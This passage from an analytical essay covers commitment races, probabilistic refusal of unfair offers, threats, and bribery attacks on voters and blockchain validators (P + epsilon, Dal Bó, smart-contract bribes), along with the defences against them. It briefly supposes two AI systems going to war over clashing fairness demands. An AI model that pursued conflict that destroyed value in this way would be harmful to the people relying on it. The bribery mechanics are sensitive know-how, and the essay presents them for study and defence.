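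The exception is correct under UDT if its condition holds, because someone who would have made the same commitment whatever the agent's policy is a fixed offerer. But if sensible agents make this exception, then someone who rushes into a commitment without considering whether it will work gets $9, which again gives people a reason to race to commit first.

Another commenter defended refusing even then. Refusing a rock's offer "punishes the prior decision to be unfair", they wrote, and that decision is the real opponent. The post's author came to think that this might better explain why races could end fairly, but was still unsure that they do. The explanation works only if the agent's refusal makes a difference to someone who can't simulate the agent. The author suggested that a complicated mind may decide by simple reasoning that a simpler mind can also follow. Slepnev's game supports this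 suggestion. The human who wrote 9 couldn't simulate the UDT agent either, but correctly concluded from one fact about it that it would give in. If the human had heard that such agents refuse, they would have had no reason to write 9.

The original claim still holds in part, since careful agents can limit the damage when their demands overlap a little, but it is much less certain that they will avoid large overlaps. Soto compares this to Go. Beating a human player is a task of fixed difficulty, so a clever enough machine will manage it, but beating a copy of itself gets harder as the machine improves. He thinks bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, because greater intelligence helps each side find ways to cooperate but also ways to get a little more than its share.

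### Economic models of commitment

Economists were studying such commitments long before anyone proposed UDT. Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), imagines someone buying a house that is worth $20,000 to them and at most $15,000 to anyone else. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying even a dollar over $16,000 would now leave the buyer worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows this must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The clerk's $10 deposit with a colleague works the same way. Schelling also saw that a bargainer might commit to demanding more than the other side can concede, in which case the deal falls through.

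Vincent Crawford modeled this danger formally in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). The bargainers decide whether to attempt a commitment before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Each hopes that only the other will find it worthwhile to back down. Sometimes neither does, and they reach no agreement, even though both chose sensibly given what they knew.

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen let attempts at commitment fail with some probability. A simplified version shows why both sides may still try to commit. Two players divide $10. Each can either wait or try to commit to demanding $9, and each attempt works half the time. If exactly one player is committed, the other takes the remaining $1. If neither is committed, they split the money evenly, and if both are, they get nothing. The table gives the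 first player's expected payoff.

| | Other player tries | Other player waits |
|---|---|---|
| First player tries | $3.75 | $7.00 |
| First player waits | $3.00 | $5.00 |

Trying to commit is better whatever the other player does, so both try. They get nothing a quarter of the time and average $3.75 each, when waiting would have given them $5 each. In the full model, where players choose how much to demand and pay a small cost to commit, Ellingsen and Miettinen find that if attempts succeed with probability q below 1, conflict occurs with probability q². If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain possible: one player takes everything, the other player takes everything, or there is a high probability of conflict.

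These results count against the claim that only foolish agents end up with incompatible demands. But they assume that an uncommitted player always accepts what is left, and UDT puts that assumption in question. Suppose the first player waits but would refuse the $1. An opponent who tries to commit then gets nothing if the attempt succeeds and $5 if it fails, an average of $2.50, and would do better to wait and take $5. An opponent who predicts the refusal will therefore wait, and the first player gets $5 instead of $3. Against an opponent who tries to commit regardless, refusing lowers the first player's average from $3 to $2.50. The policy of refusing therefore raises the first player's average payoff if more than a fifth of opponents are responsive, the same share that the clerk needed.

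## Refusing low offers only some of the time

Demands can clash even when nobody is greedy or in a hurry. Suppose the responder in a $10 ultimatum game thinks $5 is the fair offer, but the proposer calculates fairness slightly differently and offers $4.99. If the responder refuses everything below $5, a disagreement over one cent costs the two players $10. But if the responder accepts offers slightly below $5, a proposer who can predict this has a reason to offer slightly less.

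Under Yudkowsky's remedy, the responder accepts every offer of $5 or more and refuses lower ones just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by offering less than $5. Two people who honestly disagree about what is fair still usually reach a deal.

### How often to accept

A proposer who offers q dollars keeps 10 − q if the responder accepts and gets nothing otherwise. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects p × (10 − q) dollars. A fair offer would leave the proposer with $5, so a low offer doesn't pay as long as:

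p < 5 / (10 − q)

A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives the same bound for a sum of any size. If x is the share offered and half is fair, then:

p < 1 / (2(1 − x))

For an offer of $4.99 the bound is 99.8%, so the responder refuses about one such offer in 500. The pair loses about two cents on average, instead of the $10 it would lose if the responder always refused.

Yudkowsky stays just below the bound by raising it to a power slightly above 1:

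p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

| Offer | Chance that the responder accepts | Proposer's expected gain | Responder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

(Yudkowsky first rounds the probability at $4 to 83%, so he gets $4.98 and $3.32.) The responder does much worse than the proposer when the offer is low, because its aim is to keep the proposer from profiting from a low offer, not to make their payoffs equal.

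A responder who refuses everything below $5 gives the proposer the same reason to offer $5. The two policies differ only when the proposer makes a low offer anyway, by mistake, because of a different idea of fairness, or because the proposer makes everyone the same offer. The strict responder then gets nothing from a $4 offer, while Yudkowsky's responder gets $3.33 on average.

The idea grew out of Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which discusses a prisoner's dilemma played for four rounds. Each player gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one player insists on a deal worth 13 to itself and 11 to the other. Yudkowsky's answer in the post was the series of concessions described earlier. A commenter suggested accepting the unfair deal 80% of the time instead. The player who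 insisted then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal, so accepting slightly less often makes insisting a loss. The general bound is:

p < (F − D) / (U − D)

Here F is what the other player would get from the fair deal, U is what they would get from the unfair one, and D is what they get if the responder refuses.

D is zero in the ultimatum game because a refusal ends the game. If the proposer could offer $1 and then, after a refusal, offer $5, D would be 5 and the bound would be zero, so the responder should always refuse the first offer. A responder who used the table instead would let the proposer average $7.21. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning about trade in his post. Selling a buyer only half as many paperclips because the price is unfairly low does not deter the buyer if they can get the other half next door on the same terms.

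### Doves

Some responders, whom Yudkowsky calls doves, may accept low offers too readily. In his example, most responders accept $3 70% of the time, which makes the offer worth $4.90 to the proposer, but doves accept it 90% of the time, which makes it worth $6.30. If a share d of responders are doves and the proposer can't identify them, offering $3 is worth 4.90 + 1.40d dollars. That is more than $5 when more than one in 14 responders is a dove. Proposers will then offer everyone $3, and the stricter responders will average $2.10 instead of $5.

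The closer responders are to the bound, the fewer doves are needed to make a low offer profitable. With the probabilities in the table, a $3 offer is worth $4.98 to the proposer, and it becomes profitable if about one responder in 78 is a dove. If the other responders accept $3 only half the time, doves have to make up about 54% of the population. Yudkowsky suggests that people may refuse $3 much more often than his formula recommends because they live among doves.

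A stricter responder loses more money when the disagreement is honest. If it squares 5 / (10 − q) instead of raising it to the power 1.01, it accepts an offer of $4 about 69% of the time and averages $2.78 instead of $3.33. The right power therefore depends on the other players, and 1.01 suits a population with almost no doves.

### When both players resist unfairness

A proposer can use the same method against a responder who demands too much. If a robot refuses anything below $9, Yudkowsky recommends offering it $9 with a probability of at most 55%, so that nobody can get more than $5 on average by building such a robot. The proposer could also offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, which leaves the robot with $4.50 on average because it refuses the $1. As with the painted rock, Yudkowsky makes an exception for natural obstacles that nobody designed.

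Suppose the proposer thinks an offer of $4 is fair, the responder thinks $5 is fair, and both resist what they see as unfairness. The proposer can offer $5 about 40% of the time and $4 otherwise, while the responder accepts the $4 about 83% of the time. The proposer then averages just under $5 and the responder about $4. Each gets roughly what the other thinks is fair, and an average of about a dollar is lost to refusals.

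In the discussion of the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong proposed going straight to this result. Each player names a division and receives the share the other assigned them. This wastes slightly less, but it gives neither player a reason to be generous. In the example, the proposer gets $5 whether it assigns the responder $4 or nothing. One commenter imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for the other player when their own payoff is the same either way. Even a tiny penalty for unfairness would deter such players.

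This policy wouldn't deter a proposer with a little real spite. In the table, a proposer who offers $1 instead of $5 gives up three cents and costs the responder $4.45. Anyone willing to pay a cent to make the responder a dollar poorer would make the lower offer.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) turns Yudkowsky's idea into a formal procedure. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The procedure considers only the outcomes in everyone's fair set and picks one where switching to another of them couldn't help one player without hurting someone else. The post proves that such an outcome exists if the fair sets meet a technical condition, part of which is that each player always has some response to the others that it considers fair to itself.

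In one of the post's examples, two players could get 1 each by cooperating, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other should get 0.8. For every point by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1, each lowers the most it will let the other have by 0.1. If both end up with x, then:

x = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − x)

This gives x ≈ 0.77. The players lose almost a quarter of what they could have had, but they avoid a complete breakdown even though each is biased in its own favour.

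Some waste may be unavoidable, because Armstrong proved that no bargaining method can always avoid waste without giving players a reason to lie about their utility functions. Yudkowsky was responding to this proof, and he wanted to waste as little as possible without rewarding exaggerated claims.

Another approach is to reduce what players lose when they fail to agree. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) summarizes a paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues on agents that are sufficiently transparent to each other. The paper constructs strategies that, if everyone adopts them, guarantee each player at least what it would get from the trade it likes least. In a $10 game with whole-dollar offers, this would mean at least $1 each.

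But a milder failure also deters low offers less, so the responder has to refuse them more often. Raising D from 0 to 1 lowers the bound for a $4 offer from 83% to 80%, and the average waste on such an offer falls only from $1.67 to $1.60. The guarantee is worth more if the players misjudge each other and fail to agree more often than they intended.

### Threats and ultimatums

The general bound also applies to threats. F is now what the threatener gets by making no threat, U is what they get if the victim gives in, and D is what they get if they carry out the threat. In Soares and Fallenstein's story about the computer virus, F is 0, U is 100 and D is −150, in millions of dollars, so making the threat loses money on average if the AI system gives in less than 60% of the time. If someone threatened the system anyway, it would lose about $120 million on average if it gave in just under 60%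 of the time, compared with $150 million if it never gave in.

The improvement is larger in Parfit's story of the bomb and the coconut. Suppose the bomber's life is worth 100 to him and the coconut is worth 1. He then loses on average by threatening if the victim hands over the coconut less than 100/101 of the time, or about 99%. A victim who gives in with a probability of 99% deters the threat and will almost certainly survive if the bomber makes it anyway in a momentary lapse. This policy is much easier to accept than always refusing, but it doesn't answer Parfit, because the victim still chooses to die over a coconut one time in a hundred.

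The method does little against threats that are easy to carry out. Suppose Schwarz's blackmailer wants $1 and would lose the equivalent of 10 cents by ruining the victim. The victim can pay only about 9% of the time without making the blackmail profitable. If the blackmailer would lose nothing by ruining the victim, the victim can never pay.

Someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs can't calculate a safe probability of refusing, so they have to refuse every time to be sure of not rewarding the threat. But not every unpleasant demand is a threat of this kind. A landlord who evicts a tenant for not paying rent may do so because another tenant will pay. No policy the tenant adopts would change that, so the tenant should pay the rent.

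### Whose idea of fairness?

The commenter who gave the bound in *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* points out that a responder can build the same kind of curve around any fair share short of the whole sum, not just half. A responder who thinks $9 is fair would accept an offer of q with a probability just below 1 / (10 − q), which is less than 20% for an offer of $5. A proposer who simply makes the most profitable offer would then offer $9. The commenter compares the choice of curve to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player cooperates by aiming for half and defects by aiming for more.

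Yudkowsky suggests $5 because it is the Shapley value, which credits each player with the amount they add to the total, averaged over the orders in which the players could join. Neither player can get anything alone, so whoever joins second adds the full $10, and each averages $5. He argues that once players use curves like his, nobody gains by claiming a fair share larger or smaller than others would grant them. That makes an agreed standard stable, but an 80/20 standard would be stable for the same reason.

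Defenders of the method acknowledge that it does not define fairness. The 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition, and Yudkowsky hoped that working out how to use such a definition would help to find one. *Cooperative Oracles* also takes the fair sets as an input, and it allows a player to consider exploiting others perfectly fair.

The method still helps players who can't agree on a standard, as long as their standards aren't too far apart. Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war because one wanted $6.67 out of $10 and the other wanted $5. If the second AI instead accepted $3.33 just under 75% of the time, the first would average about $5 and the second about $2.50.

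### What the other player has to know

Refusing low offers some of the time deters a proposer only if the proposer knows roughly how often the responder will accept them. Players who can read each other's code can find the acceptance rate there. A proposer who can only observe responses would need to see roughly 1,400 responses to a $4 offer to distinguish an acceptance rate of 83%, at which the offer is a slight loss, from one of 85%, at which it is profitable. A stricter curve, with lower acceptance rates for low offers, is easier to learn because low offers then lose enough for people to notice.

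The responder also has to know how much there is to divide. If the proposer secretly has $20 and the responder thinks it is $10, the responder will accept an offer of $4 about 83% of the time. By offering $4, the proposer then averages $13.31, compared with $10 from an even split.

If the prior specifies how proposers respond, UDT can favour this kind of refusal. In the clerk's calculation, accepting everything earned $1 and strict refusal earned 5r dollars, where r is the share of responsive proposers. Suppose responsive proposers offer whatever earns them the most and the rest always offer $1. A responder who uses the table then earns 5r + 0.55 × (1 − r) dollars, because the responder also accepts more than half of the $1 offers. This is better than strict refusal unless every proposer is responsive. It is also better than accepting everything when r is above about 10%, whereas strict refusal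 is better than accepting everything only when r is above 20%.

But by the same calculation, a curve built around $9 does better than one built around $5, since these responsive proposers would give in to either. The responder has a reason to stop at $5 only if its prior includes proposers who would resist a larger demand, and including them brings back the unsolved problem of two players who both hold out. Nobody has derived Yudkowsky's remedy from UDT, so it doesn't settle the question. A causal theorist would add that when the responder refuses $4 because of its random number, it still gives up $4.

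DiGiovanni's objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* applies here too, since a proposer may hold out, hoping the responder will adjust. Yudkowsky's curve makes the proposer lose only a little by trying this. Suppose a proposer offers $4 to responders who regard $4 as fair, and punishes those who insist on $5 by offering them $1. Against a responder who uses the table and won't change its standard, the proposer loses three cents on average compared with offering $5. Against one who lowers its standard to $4 to avoid the punishment, the proposer gains a dollar. The tactic is therefore profitable if more than about one responder in 35 would give way. A stricter curve would make the proposer lose more by trying the tactic, but both players would also lose more whenever they honestly disagreed about what is fair.

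## A bribe that costs the briber nothing: voters who would all gain by refusing

Someone who makes offers to a group can make each member's payoff depend on what the others do. Each member may then do better by accepting, even though they would all do better if everyone refused. A briber can arrange the offers so that everyone accepts and nobody gets paid.

### Paying only if the bribe fails

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described such a bribe in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credited it to Andrew Miller. The bribe targets voters in SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which users vote on whether a statement is true. Everyone who votes with the majority gets a reward, P, so voters who expect the others to be honest do best by voting honestly too.

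Now suppose an attacker who wants the false answer to win promises P + ε, where ε is a tiny sum, to everyone who votes for it, but only if it loses. A voter who expects the truth to win gets P for voting honestly and P + ε for voting falsely. A voter who expects the false answer to win gets P for voting falsely and nothing for voting honestly. Either way, the false vote pays more. If everybody reasons like this, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing.

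The bribe works only if voters hear about the promise and believe it. On Ethereum, the attacker can make it believable by locking the money in a smart contract, a program that pays out automatically when its conditions are met. Buterin applied the scheme to Bitcoin too. At the time, miners, who add new blocks of transactions, earned 25 bitcoins for a block on the version of the ledger that won out. An attacker could promise 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who worked on a rival version, to be paid only if that version lost. Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived despite this weakness, perhaps because attackers can't be sure that miners will be selfish enough.

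The investor Warren Buffett had already proposed much the same game as a joke. The Bangor Daily News editorial *Congress vs. the billionaire* quotes his plan for passing a campaign finance bill. An "eccentric billionaire" promises that if the bill fails, $1 billion will go to whichever party gave it the most votes. Both parties vote for the bill, it passes, and the billionaire keeps the money. The editorial objected that party leaders would keep the bill from coming to a vote, which is a good defence for any group that controls its own agenda.

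### Ninety-nine voters

In Buterin's version, voters get P whether they all vote honestly or all vote falsely, so the attack harms only other people. Daniel Varga (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, gave a version that also harms the voters. Each of 99 players either helps the attacker or refuses, and the attack succeeds if at least 50 help. Players in the majority get 10 points, but if the attack succeeds, the attacker takes one point from every player.

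| Before the promise | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | 10 | 0 |
| Attack succeeds | −1 | 9 |

The attacker then promises 11 points to everyone who accepts, payable only if the attack fails.

| After the promise | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | 10 | 11 |
| Attack succeeds | −1 | 9 |

Accepting now looks better in both rows. But if all 99 players accept, they get 9 points each and the attacker collects 99, whereas if they all refuse, they get 10 each and the attacker collects nothing.

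Varga at first called accepting a dominant strategy, meaning one that is better whatever the others do. But a reader pointed out that if exactly 49 of the other 98 players accept, the remaining player's acceptance makes the attack succeed, so that player gets 9 by accepting and 10 by refusing. The table omits this case because it treats the result as settled before the player chooses.

The exception rarely gives a player who is deciding alone a reason to refuse. Accepting gains one point if fewer than 49 others accept, loses one point if exactly 49 do, and gains ten if more do. Refusing can therefore be the better choice only if the player is more than 50% sure that *exactly* 49 others will accept. If the others decide independently, each with the same probability of accepting, the chance of exactly 49 is at most about 8%.

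### What identical voters should do

Suppose all 99 voters run the same algorithm and know that they do. Under UDT, each chooses a policy for all of them at once, so always refusing (10 points) beats always accepting (9 points). But the voters do best if many of them accept and fewer than 50 do, because each voter who accepts gets an extra point as long as the attack fails.

Suppose each voter accepts independently with probability p, and let k be the number who accept. The average payoff is 10 + k/99 if k is at most 49, and 10k/99 − 1 if k is 50 or more. Averaging over k gives the following results.

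| Policy of all 99 voters | Chance that the attack succeeds | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 100% | 9.00 |
| Accept with probability 0.49 | 42% | about 7.9 |
| Accept with probability 0.40 | 2.2% | 10.26 |
| Accept with probability 0.36 | 0.2% | 10.35 |
| Always refuse | 0% | 10.00 |

For 99 voters, the best probability of accepting the bribe is about 0.36. In the discussion of Varga's post, Buterin agreed with a reader that the ideal probability approaches one half. That is right for a very large electorate, but 0.49 is much too high for 99 voters, who would do worse with it than if they all accepted every time. With 9,999 voters, a probability of 0.48 would be safe and would earn each voter about 10.48.

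These gains come from the attacker, who pays out about 420 points on average when voters accept with probability 0.40. Together the voters gain only about 26 of those points, because each one who accepts gives up the 10 points the system would have paid them for voting with the majority.

Voters who can tell themselves apart don't need to randomize. If each can see a seat number, the policy "accept in seats 1 to 49, refuse in seats 50 to 99" makes the attack fail every time and earns voters 10.49 on average. The policy is also a Nash equilibrium, because a voter who switched from accepting to refusing would get 10 instead of 11, and one who switched from refusing to accepting would get 9 instead of 10. This kind of coordination problem led Dai to revise UDT.

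Buterin doubts that such a finely balanced result could last among many real people, some of whom will be confused or make mistakes. If one refuser accepted by mistake, the others would each lose 11 points. Leaving a margin for error makes the policy safer. If only 40 seats accept, the average falls to 10.40, but the attack still fails if nine more accept by mistake.

### The incentive to leave the mixture

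In his original post, Buterin had already considered having voters choose the truth with probability 0.6 and the false answer with probability 0.4. He objected that each voter would still gain by deviating. A voter's expected payoff changes almost linearly with their own probability of accepting the bribe, so if accepting more often is an improvement, always accepting is best. When the other 98 voters accept with probability 0.40, a voter who always accepts averages 10.94, one who always refuses averages 9.80, and one who keeps to the mixture averages 10.26. If everyone follows this incentive, the attack succeeds.

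Under UDT, identical voters don't face this problem, because none of them can change policy alone. Raising the bribe doesn't help the attacker against them. If the promised bribe rises from 11 points to 30, the policy in which 49 seats accept earns them 19.9 each. But Buterin's objection still applies to voters who choose independently.

The incentive is weaker if the system pays a fixed total. Buterin mentions this as a case where mixing works better. Suppose the majority shares 990 points instead of getting 10 points each. If the attack fails, the remaining honest voters earn more the more voters take the bribe. Once ten others have accepted, an honest voter gets more than the 11-point bribe, and in a close vote almost 20. The attacker therefore has to promise nearly twice as much to make accepting attractive however many others accept. Even with a fixed total, each voter has a reason to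 accept if they expect the attack to succeed.

### When only some voters are alike

Varga concluded that voters who take account of each other's reasoning are safe from this attack, and that they don't have to assume much about one another. The second claim is too optimistic. Suppose m voters reason alike and the rest always accept. If m is at least 50, the group can defeat the attack by refusing, and each member gets 10 instead of 9. If m is less than 50, the attack succeeds even if they all refuse, and each member who refuses gets −1 instead of 9.

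Refusing therefore gains one point if the group is large enough and loses ten if it isn't. A voter should refuse only if the probability that the group is large enough exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold was 20% for the clerk, whose possible gain from refusing was larger than the possible loss.

If a successful attack costs each voter h points instead of one, the threshold becomes:

10 / (10 + h)

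It falls to 50% when the harm is 10 points and to about 9% when the harm is 100. Similar voters therefore have the strongest reason to rely on each other when an attack would seriously harm them.

Honest voters can also make refusing pointless for the rest. If 50 voters will refuse out of conscience, the attack fails whatever the other 49 do, so under UDT those 49 take the bribe and get 11 points each. A group gains by refusing only if its members can change the result together.

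### Dal Bó's three neighbours

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó studied a more powerful version of this bribe fifteen years before Buterin's post. His *Bribing Voters* (2004) describes three neighbours who own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it, which would cost each neighbour the equivalent of $10,000. The sale needs two votes out of three. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus $10,000 if that vote is decisive.

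If the other two vote the same way, a neighbour's vote doesn't change the outcome, so voting yes earns a penny. If they split, voting yes causes the sale, but the developer makes up the neighbour's loss and adds a penny. Either way, a neighbour ends up a penny better off by voting yes than by voting no. All three therefore vote yes, and because no single vote is decisive, the developer owes no compensation and gets the land for three cents.

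Varga's attacker could remove the exception in the 99-player game in the same way, by promising that if the attack succeeds with exactly 50 votes, everyone who accepted will get slightly more than one point. Accepting would then be strictly dominant, and the attacker would still pay nothing if everyone accepted.

Dal Bó shows that this method works on a committee of any size and under any majority rule except unanimity, which makes every vote decisive. The committee can lose far more than the briber gains. The developer would go ahead for a profit of $1,000, even if the neighbours lost $30,000 in total. A single owner of the green space would not sell for less than $10,000, so a decision can be cheaper to buy from a group than from one person.

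His result requires a briber who can see every vote and make each payment depend on all of them. It also requires voters who care about the outcome but not about how they vote, and who can't make binding agreements with each other. Finally, the voters must believe the briber's promises. Dal Bó (2000), in an earlier version of *Bribing Voters*, considers voters who ignore any set of promises that adds up to more than the briber stands to gain. The briber can still win for almost nothing if the gain would cover the losses of at least one pair of voters. A briber who could afford to buy a majority may therefore never have to pay for one.

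Reasoning alike helps the neighbours much more than it helps Varga's voters, because a neighbour who refuses in vain loses only a penny. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a probability w that at least one of the others will make the same choice for the same reasons, and expects the others to accept otherwise. Under UDT, the neighbour should refuse any unconditional bribe below w × $10,000. The neighbour should therefore refuse the penny if w is more than one in a million. If w is 10%, the developer has to offer each neighbour about $1,000 to get them to accept. The neighbours would have to be copies of each other to hold out for the full $10,000 they would lose, but a much weaker similarity is enough for them to refuse a penny.

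### What protects a committee

Most committees can't rely on their members to reason alike, and Dal Bó explains several institutions as ways of making bribes expensive. Secret voting stops the briber from paying for a decisive vote. The developer can then base payments only on the result, and has to compensate two of the three neighbours in full, which costs $20,000. Paying for each yes vote, regardless of how the others vote, would cost the same.

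But secrecy also stops constituents from punishing a representative who votes badly. Suppose each public yes vote costs a member $5,000 in lost chances of re-election. The developer can then get three yes votes for $15,000 by compensating each member for this loss and promising more only if that member's vote is decisive. With secret voting, constituents would blame every member if the project passed, so two members would each want $15,000, or $30,000 in total. If losing office costs a member $30,000, buying approval costs $80,000 under either system, and public voting also lets constituents remove the members who took bribes. Dal Bó concludes that general elections should be secret, while public votes suit legislatures whose constituents are well informed and can punish members effectively.

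These calculations assume that voters value the project's defeat equally and that everyone knows how much. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, drop these assumptions and find that even simple bribes can be cheap. In their three-member example, only the member knows their own loss, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum of, say, $10,000. To be certain of buying two votes, the briber must pay $20,000. Offering the same bribe to all three costs only about $8,900, because each member then expects to be decisive less often and accepts a smaller bribe.

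Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that, in general, the cheapest way to guarantee a win is to bribe at least 1.5 times as many members as the vote requires, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. Their result is harder for members to avoid than Dal Bó's, because the briber needs no complicated promises about decisive votes, and they assume that members play the equilibrium most likely to defeat the proposal rather than the one that is worst for them.

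Secrecy is also hard to keep when some votes count for more than others. Many blockchain projects are decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. If a voter holds an unusual number of tokens, their choice can be worked out from the published totals. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,844 past votes and found that, even with secret ballots, the totals would have revealed at least one voter's choice in 81% of them and every voter's choice in 29%.

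They propose adding random noise to the totals while still reporting the right winner. They estimate that this makes bribery about four times as expensive when at least five voters would have to switch to overturn the result. The noise helps much less where a few large holders decide the result. Vote buying is already a business in these organizations, and Breckenridge and colleagues estimate the market around one of them, Curve, at more than $250 million.

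Bribers can use secrecy too. *Liquefaction* (2024) describes a "Dark DAO", a hidden cartel whose members sell the use of their votes through a contract and can't override how it votes. Other voters don't see who has sold. If the contract controls the vote directly, the buyer doesn't have to infer from the totals whether the seller obeyed.

### Deposits, penalties and appeals

Voting systems can also make voters risk their own money. Buterin favours large deposits, with voters on the losing side forfeiting more when the vote is closer. If the deposit in Varga's game were 1,000 points and a narrow loser forfeited all of it, the attacker would have to promise each voter more than 1,010 points. The most the attacker might have to pay would rise from 539 points to about 49,500. A successful attack would still cost the attacker nothing, but fewer people could make the promise credible. Voters would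 also lose more if they refused and too few others did, so those who rely on others reasoning similarly would have to be even more confident that the others will refuse.

Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, compare two other kinds of bribe, offered to people who help run a blockchain. If the briber pays for obedience whether or not the attack works, honesty is not an equilibrium, because when everyone else is honest, one person can take the money without causing any damage. If the briber pays only when the attack works, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is everyone taking the bribe. The P + epsilon scheme pays only when the attack fails, so voters have a reason to leave the honest equilibrium, but a successful attacker pays nothing.

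Confiscating the deposits of people who misbehave can make honesty an equilibrium again, even when the briber pays for obedience. But Karakostas and colleagues find that confiscation works less well against the most destructive attacks, because the deposits are in the blockchain's own token. If an attack would destroy the token's value, people have little reason to protect their deposits.

Bribes can be small compared with the wealth they threaten. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, wrote working contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators, who vote on which blocks belong in the ledger. About $115 billion in deposits backed the system, yet they estimate that bribes of less than 0.09 ether, about $334, could get validators to replace a recent block. The contracts pay automatically, and a validator who accepts a bribe doesn't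 break any rule that would cost them their deposit.

For this attack to work, the briber has to be in charge of proposing two blocks in a row, and many validators have to accept the bribe. According to the formula of Soóki-Tóth and colleagues, a briber with almost no deposits of their own would need validators holding more than 53% of the deposits to accept. Validators holding the other 47% could stop the attack by always refusing, whatever their reasons.

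Appeals make a bribe more expensive by increasing the number of people an attacker must be ready to pay. Kleros, an online court whose jurors earn money by voting with the final majority, lets a losing party appeal to a jury of twice the size plus one. A case can go from three jurors to seven, then fifteen, then thirty-one. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, report that under the court's rules, appeal jurors should look for signs of bribery, including P + epsilon attacks.

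Someone who would lose from the attack can make a rival promise. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* points out that in the resulting auction, the winner pays nothing and the loser may have to pay almost half the voters. Voters then do best by supporting the side that loses, so the higher bidder can't be sure of winning. One reply to the post cites the takeover battle between Unocal and Mesa Petroleum as a case in which both sides made such offers to shareholders. The threat of a counter-offer is a serious deterrent when one person's gain is another's loss, but gives little protection when the damage is spread thinly over many people.

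The designers of a system can go further and reward anyone who refuses alone. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) analyses n watchers who should raise an alarm if they see an attack. If only one does, it earns λ(n − 1) + c, where λ is a penalty for each silent watcher and c is a fixed sum. With ten watchers, and λ and c both set at $1,000, a lone alerter earns $10,000. A briber who wants silence to be every watcher's best choice must offer each of them $10,000, or $100,000 in all. Doubling the number of watchers would raise the total to $400,000. Adding members made Dal Bó's committee no harder to bribe, because one honest vote there would not change the outcome.

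### Signing an agreement or trusting to similarity

Voters could also bind one another. Suppose Varga's players draw up a contract that takes effect once 50 of them have signed, and fines any signatory 11 points for accepting the bribe. Accepting never gains a player more than 10 points, so a signatory refuses even under CDT. The signatories don't have to think alike or trust each other, because the fine changes what each of them gets by accepting. Dal Bó thinks political parties may serve partly to enforce agreements of this kind. Talking beforehand would not help the neighbours in his example, because voting yes would still be best for each of them.

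It is hard to get people to sign the contract. If 50 others have signed, a player who stays out gets 11 points while the signatories get 10. Signing helps a player only when exactly 49 others have signed, so the contract depends on the same unlikely coincidence as refusing the bribe without a contract. Buterin makes this objection to conditional contracts in general. A contract that needs all 99 signatures would prevent this free riding, but a single stubborn or bribed player could block it.

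Voters who rely on similar reasoning don't need signatures or fines, and they can refuse even when the ballot is secret. A contract that fines people for how they vote can't work with a secret ballot, because the voters can't see each other's votes any more than the briber can. But similar reasoning doesn't change any voter's payoffs, so the causal theorist's objection to refusing alone in the ultimatum game applies here too, unless that voter's vote is decisive. UDT recommends refusing only to the extent that the voters' choices are linked, and nobody in Varga's game can link them by wishing to cooperate. A voter who thinks it 80% likely that at least 49 others reason the same way should sign the contract if it would otherwise fall one signature short, and should take the bribe if there is no contract.
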